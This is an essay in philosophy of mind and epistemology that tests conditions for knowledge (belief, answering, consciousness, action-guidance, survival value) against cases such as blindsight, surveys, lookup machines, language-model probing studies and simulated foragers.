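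### Answers that feel like guesses

Colin Radford described almost the opposite case in 1966. Jean is certain that he has never learned any English history. When someone asks him for the dates of some events, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth I, he thinks he is guessing, but many of his answers are correct. Surprised, he concludes that he must have learned some history after all. Radford argued that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, because he had learned and remembered it, but that he did not believe it.

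Jean can answer, so the belief condition, not the answering requirement, is the obstacle to saying that he knew. Whether he knew also depends on which part of Wolpert's work we use. The definition of physical knowledge doesn't require confidence, so it doesn't rule out knowledge for the questions that Jean always gets right. But in Wolpert's opening example, the agent believes that her answer is correct, and Jean doesn't believe that his is.

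Philosophers who think knowledge requires belief have responded in different ways. Lehrer denied that Jean knows, which fits what he later wrote about Truetemp. Armstrong thought the case too unclear to test a theory with, and suggested that Jean might believe both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not. In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2012), Rose and Schaffer argue that such an examinee believes the date all along, in the sense that the information is stored in memory and available. They say panic or lack of confidence only masks the belief, as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

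Blindsight is a condition in which people answer correctly while thinking they are guessing. Damage to the part of the brain that first processes visual signals leaves them blind in some or all of their field of vision. They say they see nothing there, but if an experimenter insists that they guess, they often do much better than chance.

Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested one such patient, G.Y., in *Post-Decision Wagering Objectively Measures Awareness* (2007). On each of 200 trials, he said whether a target had appeared in his blind field, then bet a small or large sum that he was right. He was right about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected from guessing, but he placed the large bet on only about half of his correct answers. He bet much more successfully when the target appeared in his normal field, even though the experimenters had made it faint enough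 to keep his accuracy about the same.

A cautious gambler might bet low even when fairly sure, so the bets are not a perfect measure of confidence. But the comparison between the two fields makes it likely that G.Y. did not realise which of his answers were good. His answers also carried little information about the target, about 0.12 bits each out of a possible 1 if his errors were equally common in both directions.

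G.Y. fails Wolpert's definition because he is sometimes wrong. A patient who always guessed correctly would pass, because the definition does not account for doubt. Algorithmic knowledge does, and a blindsight patient who could say "I don't know" would usually say it. Whether such people count as knowing therefore depends on whether the rules allow them to decline to answer.

The philosopher Ned Block has imagined a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the right answer about his blind field comes to mind. Like Truetemp, he would have confident, correct thoughts that he could not explain, but his information would come through his own eyes rather than a surgeon's device. Anyone who thinks that the patient knows and Truetemp does not must explain why it matters how the information arrives when both ways are equally reliable.

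### Surveys of ordinary judgement

Radford and his critics disagreed about what English speakers would say, but none of them surveyed English speakers. For *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) offered passers-by at the University of Wisconsin a candy bar to read one of five stories. In one, Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death, but she panics in the exam, decides she will have to guess, and writes "1603". For each story, thirty people said whether the main character knew the fact in question, and another thirty said whether the character believed it.

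| Story | Said "knows" | Said "believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics and thinks she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| A driver forgets that a bridge is closed and heads for it | 67% | 50% |
| A professor has seen proof that her athletes are as able as others, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| A woman who has just watched a horror film panics when a friend turns on a tap | 83% | 30% |
| A husband refuses to admit that his wife is having an affair | 87% | 67% |

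Overall, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The differences for the driver and the husband could be due to chance. When the researchers asked another 40 people directly whether someone can know something without believing it, 21 said yes.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the results with an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to think and act in a certain way. Someone can have a capacity and seldom use it, as a juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air but usually drop one. On this view, Kate can produce the date even though she lacks the usual tendency to rely on it. This account is close to the answering requirement, but it also covers acting on information without putting it into words.

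The results depend heavily on the word "believes". When the question was whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes. Rose and Schaffer put both original questions to the same 35 people, and 18 of them said that Kate knew but did not believe. But when they explained "believe" as still holding the information in her mind, even if she could not access it, about 60% said that she both knew and believed. This last result is weaker evidence because the explanation nearly gives people the answer.

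Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, also asked participants about a cash register, a border collie called Cassie, and God. Cassie barks four times when asked what 2 + 2 is, and nine times for 4 + 5. According to Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, 28% of the participants said that Cassie knew that 2 + 2 = 4 but did not believe it. A fourth story was about Karen, a student who gets full marks in physics by answering that the Earth goes round the Sun, but still accepts her parents' teaching that it does not. In this case, 46% said that she knew that the Earth goes round the Sun but did not believe it. Murray and colleagues conclude that knowledge, unlike belief, does not require mental assent.

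Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that people use "believe" in two senses. A thin belief is just information that someone represents and stores as true, while a thick belief involves something more, such as endorsing that information or feeling committed to it. To test this with Karen's story, they divided 329 people into three groups. Among those who read the original version, 37% said that she knew but did not believe. This fell to 12% among those asked whether "at least on some level" she thought that the Earth goes round the Sun. For Cassie's story, with 322 people in three groups, the corresponding figures were 16% and 8%.

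The figures for Cassie are weak evidence of knowledge without belief. In other surveys, between 10% and 20% of people say that someone can know a falsehood, so a result of 16% may reflect little more than loose use of "know". The result for Karen is stronger evidence, though it may partly reflect the habit of saying that a student "knows the material" if she can reproduce it in an exam.

These surveys also give some evidence on whether people think correct answers are enough. In the replication with the original story, only 48% said that Cassie knew that 2 + 2 = 4, although the story describes her as able to solve such problems. The doubt is reasonable. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he was responding to small movements his questioners made without noticing. Hans could not answer correctly when his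 questioners did not know the answer.

People are even less willing to count a lucky guess as knowledge. Buckwalter and colleagues described Sloan, who has skipped every astronomy class and picks the right answer at random in a multiple-choice exam. A third of the study's 107 participants answered each question. Of those asked about knowledge, only 17% said that Sloan knew the answer at least on some level. Sloan and Kate both write down a correct answer that feels like a guess, but Kate's comes from having studied.

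In the blog post *problematizing b condition on knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found a good deal of agreement between the two sides of the dispute. Both think that a fact has to register with the knower in some way, even if the knower doesn't fully believe it. This would exclude the rock, but it leaves registering undefined. If a thin belief is only stored information, a notebook would seem to have thin beliefs, unless storing something *as true* already requires a mind. A thinner notion of belief makes it easier to maintain that every knower believes what it knows, but it also makes the belief condition less able to explain why rocks and notebooks know nothing.

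### A machine that looks up its answers

Block designed another imaginary case to show that giving sensible answers is not enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he supposed that programmers write down every sensible conversation possible in an hour of typing. When someone types a first remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each reply, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again prints the next line. The machine could pass for a person for an hour, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

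The table can be correct about history and geography only because its programmers were. It has no sensor, so it cannot detect whether it is raining now. Block's programmers could add one and write a separate set of conversations for each of its readings. The machine would then answer questions about the weather as well as a person could, but the main problem would remain, because it would still only be looking up its answers.

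Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a way to distinguish such a machine from one that knows. The proposal compares the number of independent outputs that a system can produce, N, with the length of a full description of the system, C:

intelligence density = log N / C

Outputs are independent if one cannot use any of them to predict another. A system memorises if it has to grow to answer more questions. It knows a domain, such as multiplication, if a fixed mechanism can answer an unlimited range of questions about it, so that N keeps growing while C stays the same.

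For example, Choi estimates that the method of multiplication taught in schools takes about 800 bits to describe, including the table for single digits. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so log₂ N is about 6.6n, and the density is 6.6n/800. This is about 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 1.65 for 200-digit numbers, and it grows without limit as n increases. A table of all products up to 100 × 100 takes about 70,000 bits, which gives a density of about 0.0002, and a larger table would have an even lower density.

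Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible conversation, is the extreme case. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. Storing a reply to each would take about 10⁴⁰³ bits, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build the machine, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. Choi's measure also covers this imaginary machine, because its density would be practically zero however convincing its conversation was.

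The measure gives a rock a value close to zero because a rock has almost no outputs that vary independently. It classifies both the human brain and language models as knowing. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length computes without knowing, because adding longer numbers requires a larger circuit.

This distinction is useful, but it does not match what most people mean by knowing a fact. Kate memorised the date of Elizabeth's death, and there is no general method for working out when queens died. Nearly everyone would say that she knew the date before she panicked, yet she learned it by memorising, which Choi contrasts with knowing. Similarly, whether the rock is in sunlight is a single question with two possible answers, so it does not belong to a domain that can grow. The proposal describes mastery of a subject like arithmetic, but it is little help in deciding who knows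 that the Sun is out.

The formula may also count a cliff that echoes as having knowledge. The cliff returns a different sound for every different shout. Longer shouts allow more possibilities, so N has no limit, while C is fixed because the cliff stays the same. Choi also requires the outputs to be correct, but a correct echo is easy to specify. By this measure, the cliff knows how to repeat shouts. One could reply that repeating is not a domain of knowledge, but the formula includes no test for which domains are.

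### Language models

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. Such models are too small to store an answer to every question people ask, so they are not lookup tables like Block's. They also differ from Brandom's parrot, because a model that calls a card red can usually also say that the card is coloured and not green.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such models, has knowledge in the full sense. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them calling it "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, desire and wonder. They think we should start with what ChatGPT plainly does rather than with the details of its computation or a theory of the mind. It answers questions and makes suggestions, and they argue that anything that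 answers questions knows things, and anything that knows things has beliefs. They do not think its mistakes count against this, since people also make mistakes and reason badly.

The argument's weak point is the word "answers". In Wolpert's sense, the light sensor answers questions too, and Cappelen and Dever would presumably not conclude that it has beliefs. If answering a question requires understanding it, their conclusion follows more easily, but critics will deny that ChatGPT answers anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that people speak literally when they say that ChatGPT answered them, and that critics need a reason to treat this as a figure of speech. One possible reason is that people readily treat things as human. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that such assumptions affect people's judgements about chatbots, though it agrees with Cappelen and Dever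 that traditional theories of language and mind contain similar assumptions.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended an opposing view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and does not know what the words refer to.

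The story contains both a philosophical claim and a prediction, and the prediction has not held up. Language models now give sensible advice on practical problems that are new to them, and developers train many of them on images as well as text. A critic can still claim that the models don't understand the advice they give, but can no longer use the quality of the answers as evidence. The critic needs some other account of what understanding requires, such as contact with the things that words stand for.

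*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by Alex Grzankowski and colleagues, takes a position between these two. It examines arguments that models do not really have mental states because their abilities break down in unfamiliar situations, or because their training explains their behaviour without any need for a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither kind of argument decisive. They say we may credit models with states such as knowledge and belief, if we understand these in an undemanding way, but advise more caution about consciousness.

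### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Even if giving a correct answer were enough for knowledge, a wrong answer might not show that a model lacks it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models encode facts that they fail to state. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some method of scoring answers, using information from the model, separates the right answers from the wrong ones. For a given question,

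K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of pairs)

where each pair consists of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one. Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building is. With two correct answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs. If the correct answer scores higher in five of them, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The model knows the fact perfectly, relative to that way of scoring, if K is 1 for every phrasing of the question.

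An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the intermediate steps of the model's computation. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score separates right from wrong answers clearly better than every external score.

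The researchers tested three fairly small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions that asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, the company that made a product, or a musician's record label. Each model generated 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them. The researchers added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. To get the internal score, they trained a simple classifier on other questions to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct.

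The internal score measured more knowledge than any external score in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers used only one phrasing of each question, so "perfect" knowledge means a perfect ranking for that phrasing.

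One of the two external scores corresponds to supplying an answer, which White required of a knower. The other corresponds to saying yes or no to a proposed answer, as Wolpert's devices do. Jack could do only the second for his neighbour in 23-H. The models in this study did worse than Jack, because on average their internal states separated right answers from wrong ones better than their replies of "True" did.

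Unlike the readout for Flint's video camera, the classifier probably did not supply the knowledge. It is linear, so it only adds up weighted features of the model's internal state, and the researchers did not train it on the questions they tested. It had learned how the model's state generally differs between right and wrong answers, but not who had married whom. In this respect it resembles the rule that Monti's team used to read a patient's answers from his brain scans.

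But the patient understood the questions, so the answers were his. The classifier reads a state that the model did not produce to communicate anything, and in the 9% of cases the fact never appeared in the model's answers, whereas Jean's memory at least led him to write the right date. For the questions in that 9%, what Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge is much closer to ascribed knowledge, since an outside observer can find the answer in the model but the model does not give it. Their own use of the classifier illustrates this. When they used it to choose the best of the 1,000 answers, the results improved by 12% over the model's usual method of answering. They estimate that a further 40% improvement would be possible if the model produced the right answers often enough for the classifier to choose them.

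## Whether knowledge needs consciousness, or information put to use

Wolpert had his own explanation of why the knowledge operator credits a rock with knowledge. According to Wolpert, the operator "does not reflect the fact that knowledge is held by a sentient agent". He connected this with the ability to answer questions, so his explanation combines two claims:

- Any sentient agent that knows something can answer questions about it.
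- Only sentient things know anything.

Wolpert states that sentient knowers can answer questions, and seems to assume that only sentient things know. The second claim does not follow from the first, just as the fact that every human pilot can read an altimeter does not mean that only humans can fly.

A claim about sentient knowers also cannot show by itself that the rock knows nothing. The rock's failure to answer shows only that it is not a sentient knower. Wolpert needs the stronger claim that every knower, sentient or not, can answer. He could get this by adding that only sentient things know, but that premise already excludes the rock and makes the questions unnecessary.

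His formal definition of physical knowledge does not mention sentience, and his own thermometer satisfies it. Restricting the world-states to those in which a sentient agent is alive, as he does in his opening example, would not exclude the thermometer. If Alice stands beside it in every world-state, its setup and conclusion functions keep the same values and still satisfy all three clauses. The definition would also have to require that the thing the functions describe be conscious.

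### Smithies on blindsight

Declan Smithies, a philosopher at Ohio State University, defends such a condition in his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019). A being is conscious in his sense if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Smithies (2019), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, a blog post about the book, gives the main argument:

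1. To know something, one must have justification for believing it.
2. All justification for beliefs depends on consciousness.
3. So a being without consciousness knows nothing.

Armstrong would reject the demand for justification, since he compared basic knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer. Other reliabilists accept the demand but think a reliable source can meet it without conscious experience. Smithies argues against them in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* (2019), starting from patients who often guess correctly what is in the blind part of their visual field. He allows that these patients can discover how reliable their guesses are and infer that a particular guess is probably right. The question is whether they can know without this inference, as most people know at a glance whether the lights are on.

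Smithies thinks the patients' unconscious information does not justify belief. They do not form beliefs about the blind area until they learn that their guesses are reliable. This seems perfectly rational, because losing some of their vision has not impaired their judgement. But a rational person believes what the evidence supports, so if the unconscious information justified a belief, withholding that belief would be less than fully rational. He compares the patients to someone who wakes from an operation with a hidden implant that lets her guess how many fingers a doctor is holding up behind her head. She has no reason to favour one number over another, so she should not believe that any particular number is correct.

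Smithies imagines super-blindsight, in which beliefs about the blind area arise spontaneously, to answer the objection that blindsight patients lack knowledge only because they lack beliefs. He thinks a patient with super-blindsight would be less rational than the others, because the patient would believe things without evidence, and that the missing element is conscious experience. Roberto Pereira, a commenter on the post, objected that a true belief from a reliable source is knowledge, and that requiring more is too demanding.

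The argument also overlooks another difference between blindsight and ordinary sight. The patients know that they are blind in part of their visual field, which is a strong reason to distrust whatever comes to mind about it. A reliabilist can agree that they should withhold belief and explain this by their reason for distrust, as some do for Truetemp. Super-blindsight does not remove that reason. A better test would be a creature whose only sight was unconscious and which had never had cause to distrust it. It is much less clear that such a creature should withhold belief, and the caution of actual patients is no guide to the answer. (Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, also distinguishes actual blindsighters from stipulated ones.)

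Smithies's second argument does not depend on how cautious patients are. When a woman sees a cat, her experience justifies her in believing that there is a cat. Because she can notice the experience, it also justifies her in believing that she has good reason to think so. Unconscious information cannot do both. If it justified a belief about a cat, someone could be justified in thinking "There is a cat there, and I have no justification for believing it." Smithies holds that nobody could be justified in thinking this.

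Another commenter, Eric Thomson, answered that a scientist studying the patient might see that the patient's beliefs are justified even if the patient cannot. He added that the patient could then think, more humbly, that there is a cat there but that he does not know whether he is justified in believing it. Smithies replied that this is irrational too, because nobody should hold a belief without a view on whether it is justified.

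This standard is hard to reconcile with what he says about animals. In Ohio State University's *What Is It to Know Something, and Do Dogs Have Knowledge?*, Smithies finds it very plausible that a dog can gain knowledge by seeing or smelling food in a bowl. The dog presumably has no view about justification. He can reply that its experience would justify such a view if the dog could form one. But then a knower need not be able to assess its own evidence, and a reliabilist can ask why a reliable source without experience wouldn't be enough for the dog.

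Jessie Munton raised a different difficulty. A super-blindsighter might learn to recognise a faint feeling that accompanies his correct beliefs. This feeling seems to do what Smithies says experience does, though it is nothing like seeing. Smithies answered that a feeling of confidence can itself be unjustified, whereas a visual experience cannot. If he is right, knowledge through perception requires a particular kind of conscious experience.

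### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that looks and acts exactly like a person but has no experiences. Smithies assumes that we can conceive of zombies but takes no position on whether they are possible. On his view, a zombie can represent its surroundings, and these representations help to explain how it makes breakfast and gets to work. But it has no justification for believing anything, so it knows nothing. He also denies that it has beliefs, because he holds that beliefs are states that can justify other beliefs. He calls the zombie's states "z-liefs" instead.

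A zombie astronaut, with no consciousness, could look out of a lander and radio that a certain rock is in sunlight. It could answer any follow-up question, correct itself if it had picked out the wrong rock, and decide where to put a solar panel. According to Smithies, it would know no more about the light than the rock does.

Functionalists disagree. They define a mental state by what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Some separate knowledge from consciousness and would say that the zombie astronaut knows about the light but feels nothing. Others explain consciousness in the same functional way, so they would say that anything that worked exactly as a person does would be conscious and that zombies could not exist. On both views, anything that does everything a human knower does has knowledge too.

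Smithies objects to the functional explanation of consciousness on the grounds that we can easily conceive of zombies. This is a good objection to the view that "conscious" means "having certain functions", but it is weaker against the view that consciousness turns out to consist of those functions, as water turned out to be H₂O.

Peter Hiett asked whether beliefs become "a bit of a spare wheel" if zombies manage without them. Smithies replied that a zombie's states only cause its behaviour, whereas a person's beliefs and perceptions also give reasons for it. If he is right about justification, that difference is real. But the zombie example is not independent evidence for his view, because someone who already thinks that using reliable information well is enough for knowledge will say that the zombie knows.

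### Knowledge outside awareness

People know many things while not thinking about them, even in dreamless sleep, so a knower need not be conscious of the fact, or conscious at all at the time. In his book, Smithies links stored beliefs to consciousness through the conscious judgments they are disposed to cause. On his view, a sleeping woman believes that her father is called Tom because, if the question came up while she was awake, she would consciously judge that he is.

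Requiring only a disposition to cause a conscious judgement allows for knowledge during sleep and general anaesthesia, but it makes the consciousness condition much more like the answering requirement. Both now depend on what the person would do if a question came up, and both become doubtful when an injury has permanently destroyed that ability. The judgement must also occur in whoever stores the information. Otherwise a diary would meet the condition because a note in it would cause a conscious judgement in anyone who read it, and the rock would meet it because its heat would cause one in an astronaut who measured it.

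Some information never reaches consciousness but still guides what people do. English speakers say "big red barn" and not "red big barn", though few could state a rule for the order. Linguists often describe them as knowing such rules. On Smithies's view, they know that "red big barn" sounds wrong, because they can consciously judge that it does, but not the rule that explains why. The same would hold for the cyclist who steers left before turning right. Thomson thought that disregarding such information was a mistake, since much of what shapes adults' inferences comes from early childhood and is no longer accessible to them.

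People disagree less about these cases than about zombies. Calling a speaker's grasp of word order "unconscious knowledge" rather than "a skill" doesn't change any prediction about the speaker. But anyone who calls it knowledge accepts that information can count as knowledge because of how a person uses it, even if the person is never aware of it.

### Being guided by a fact

In *How Knowledge Works* (1999) and later in the book *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), John Hyman argued that knowing a fact is the ability to be guided by it. Someone who knows that it is raining can take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or conclude that the washing is wet, and can do each for the reason that it is raining.

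An example from Jennifer Hornsby illustrates the difference between being guided by a fact and acting on a belief that happens to be true. Edmund skates only at the edge of a pond because a friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend wanted to keep him away from the middle and had no idea whether the ice there was thin, but it is. Edmund's belief explains where he skates, but the thinness of the ice does not, because he would have kept to the edge even if the ice had been thick. So the fact does not guide him, and he does not know that the ice is thin.

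On this account, a paralysed patient can know things, because forming a belief is one way of being guided. Someone who never acts on what they know can still know it, because an ability can go unused. The account excludes the rock because sunlight is a cause of its warming but not a reason for it. When a sunbather moves her towel because the Sun has moved, the Sun's position counts in favour of moving it, whereas nothing counts in favour of the rock's getting warmer.

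A cold room causes the thermostat to turn on the boiler, but the cold is a reason to heat the house only for the people in it. Hyman's account therefore excludes the thermostat if a reason has to be a reason for the thing that acts. Animals and infants are harder to classify, because some philosophers think that only a creature with language can act for reasons. The account may also be circular, because many philosophers who write about reasons hold that a fact can be someone's reason only if they know it. If they are right, we cannot use reasons to explain what knowledge is.

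Nick Hughes argued in 2014 that the ability to be guided by a fact is not enough for knowledge, because a fact can guide someone who is merely lucky. A possible example is a case that Goldman introduced in 1976 and Nozick later discussed, in which Henry sees the one real barn among many papier-mâché copies. If Henry drives up to the barn to shelter from the rain, he seems to do so because there is a barn there. But if, as Goldman held, he does not know that it is a barn, then being guided by a fact does not guarantee knowing it.

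### Flint's go-karts

Flint wanted a test that refers only to what a physical system does. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he considers defining knowledge as whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. He noticed that as a system learns about its surroundings, its success comes to depend on their being a certain way. For example, a computer searching the sky for a satellite might have only enough power to send it one message. Before the search, the computer has about the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, it will succeed if the satellite is where it has calculated and fail otherwise.

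To measure this commitment, Flint proposed to "kidnap" the agent. We leave it in one environment for a while, move it suddenly to a similar one, and compare its performance there with how it would have performed had it started there. The more its performance suffers from the move, the more it had learned about the first environment.

He applied the test to three computer-driven go-karts, each about to enter a right-hand bend that suddenly becomes a left-hand one. The first plans its route with a camera and has already begun to turn right, so it takes the bend badly. The second is simpler. It drives straight until it hits a wall and then adjusts its course, so the change doesn't affect it. The third is the simple kart with added sensors and a hard drive that records everything. It stores more information about the track than the planning kart, but it still drives the same way as the simple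 one, so by this test it has no knowledge. Mutual information alone would have ranked the recording kart above the planning one.

An ordinary thermostat resembles the kart that bumps into walls. If we move it to a warmer room, it soon behaves as if it had always been there. A thermostat that has learned when one family comes home would heat another family's house at the wrong hours. Only the thermostat that learns has knowledge by this test, although both act effectively. The test cannot show that the rock has knowledge, because the rock has no task that it could perform worse.

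However, the test misses anything that is equally useful everywhere. A child who has learned to multiply loses nothing by moving to another school. Flint discusses a man who learns to use a search engine, and points to an environment where the man would do badly because search engines give false results. That approach doesn't work for multiplication, because correct multiplication doesn't give false results in any environment.

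Flint rejected the definition because of a different counterexample, the ship that sinks with an accurate map on board before anyone has used the map. A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to the recording kart, since someone could retrieve its hard drive just as someone could have boarded the ship. The commenter thought the real difference was how much computation it would take to use the map and the recording.

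Hyman's account handles the ship better because it depends on what the sailors were able to do. Until the ship sank, they could have steered by the shape of the coast or described it to another crew, so they knew that shape. The account also distinguishes the sailors from the map, which never had such abilities.

### Information that a system needs in order to survive

A year after his paper about the rock, Wolpert published a way to separate information that matters to a system from mere correlation, and this time he used neither questions nor sentience. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs in order to maintain its own existence. Their method has six steps:

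1. Divide the world into a system, with states x, and its surroundings, with states y, and choose a period of time.
2. Choose a viability function V, which measures how well the system is maintaining itself at the end of the period.
3. Measure the mutual information between the system and its surroundings at the start.
4. Scramble the correlation by replacing the joint probabilities p(x, y) with p(x) × p(y). Each state of the system remains as common as before, and so does each state of the surroundings, but they no longer match.
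5. Let the original and scrambled versions run under the same physical laws, and compare V at the end. The difference is the value of the information.
6. Scramble only some distinctions at a time, to find the smallest amount of information that preserves the original viability. This is the amount of semantic information.

For example, some birds store food and remember where they put it. If we swapped the birds between forests, their memories would fit the wrong forest, and more of them would starve. Their memories therefore contain semantic information. A hurricane also keeps itself going for a time, but it would last about as long over any other stretch of warm ocean under a cool atmosphere, so its information about its surroundings has little value.

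Kolchinsky and Wolpert worked through a small model in which food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. An agent begins in the middle with exact information about where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat anything up to one place away, so it makes no difference to the agent whether the food is in the second, third or fourth place. If we merge those three, the information that remains is

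2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits

About 59% of the agent's information therefore matters to its survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider rocks in fields over a year. Swapping the rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble into dust, so their information about the fields has very little value. The same seems true of rocks on the Moon. Suppose that half of a large number of rocks are hot and sunlit, and the other half are cold and shaded. Each rock carries one bit of information about the light, but the rocks would last just as long if we mixed up their positions.

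This result depends on how we measure viability. Here the measure is negative entropy, so a system is more viable the fewer states it is spread across. Suppose we describe each lunar rock only by its temperature and wait a short time. Without scrambling, half the rocks are still hot and half are still cold, so the entropy is 1 bit. With scrambling, there are four equally common cases: rocks that stayed hot in the Sun, hot rocks cooling in the shade, cold rocks warming in the Sun, and rocks that stayed cold in the shade. If these have four different temperatures, the entropy is 2 bits. Scrambling has reduced viability by 1 bit, so the rock's information about sunlight does count as semantic. The difference disappears once all the rocks have adjusted to their new positions.

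We can avoid this by choosing a longer period, or by measuring viability as the probability that the rock stays in one piece, a kind of measure the authors also allow. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, but they point out that it has to make sense for any physical system, and they suggest that one might eventually derive it from the system's own dynamics. Until someone does, the observer partly determines whether the rock has semantic information, just as the observer partly determined whether it knew anything under the older definition.

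Whether a thermostat's information helps it survive depends on what we count as the system. If the system is only the box on the wall, scrambling its connection with the room's temperature will make the people in the house uncomfortable, but the box will last about as long. If the system is the whole house in a cold winter, the same scrambling may let the pipes freeze and burst, so the information helps the house survive. Even the box alone benefits from the information if its owner would throw away a faulty thermostat, and the same is true of a thermometer. This shows that people care about the instrument's readings, which is a poor reason to say that the instrument knows anything.

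**The bacterium.** Some bacteria find food by swimming towards higher concentrations of nutrients. They constantly gather new information, so the method has to scramble what they detect at each step instead of a correlation that exists at the start. The relevant measure is transfer entropy, which adds up how much the surroundings at each step tell us about the system's next state, beyond what its present state already tells us:

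Σ I(next state of system ; present state of surroundings | present state of system)

*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a simulated bacterium on a grid of 100 cells. At each step, the bacterium counts the nearby nutrients, up to nine. If it finds any and the count has not fallen since the last step, it keeps going in the same direction; otherwise it moves at random. It starves after 20 steps without food.

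Over 20,000 runs, reducing the number of nutrients it could count from nine to four hardly affected its chances of survival, but a limit of three or fewer lowered them considerably. When nutrients appeared half as often, a limit of three was enough to keep survival within 10% of its normal level, because there were rarely more than a few nutrients nearby to count.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, had found a similar threshold in a simpler forager. It detects food within a distance R, turns towards it and collects anything that comes within a smaller distance r. The researchers added an error to the direction, spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle, so that each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 levels of error. The forager always reaches its target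 as long as η is below the value at which

sin(πη) = r/R

In the main simulations, R is four times r, so η is about 0.08. The forager can then be wrong by up to about 14 degrees in either direction, and it needs about 3.6 bits from each detection. More precision made almost no difference. Foragers with good sensors survived for about 750 time steps on average, while the researchers' formula gives only 40 to 50 for one that turns in random directions.

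These are simulations of a few simple rules. *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses possible experiments in a flow reactor and with synthetic cells.

### Useful information and knowledge

The bacterium's information about food differs from the rock's information about sunlight in a way that does not depend on a clever readout. Still, much of what people know does nothing to keep them alive. Memorising the Roman emperors probably won't help a woman live longer, so this information would be meaningless by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. And if a man knows that a building is on fire and runs in to rescue a child, his knowledge may shorten his life. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat information that harms a system's survival as a way of being mistaken about the world, but the man is correct that the building is on fire.

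The method also has trouble with redundant information. If a bird remembers two stores of food and needs only one, we can scramble either memory without harming the bird, so neither memory is necessary by itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that there may then be several equally good ways to divide the bird's information into what matters and what does not. Yet we would ordinarily say that the bird knows where both stores are.

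Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory is about what information means to a system and does not mention knowledge, so none of this refutes it. But it does suggest that if correlation must be put to use to count as knowledge, the relevant uses must include more than survival. Hyman's account allows this, since people can be guided by facts in pursuit of any aim, but unlike Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, it relies on reasons.

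The table applies five conditions to one fact for each system: sunlight for the rock, temperature for the two instruments, food for the bacterium and a six-month-old infant, and the colour of a card for a language model that can process images. It excludes contrived readouts like the uranium atom, which would let almost anything count as answering.

| System | Belief | Answering | Consciousness | Guides action | Helps it survive |
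|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No | No, over a year |
| Thermometer with two settings | No | Disputed: correct output, no understanding | No | No | Only because owners discard faulty ones |
| Thermostat with a heating and cooling switch | Disputed: McCarthy thought so | Disputed: correct output, no understanding | No | Disputed: the goal is its owner's | Only because owners discard faulty ones |
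| Bacterium | Disputed: it may represent food without believing anything | No | Disputed, though few think so | Disputed: it seeks food, but perhaps not for reasons | Yes |
| Infant | Disputed: some think belief needs language | No | Yes | Yes, though some think reasons need language | Yes |
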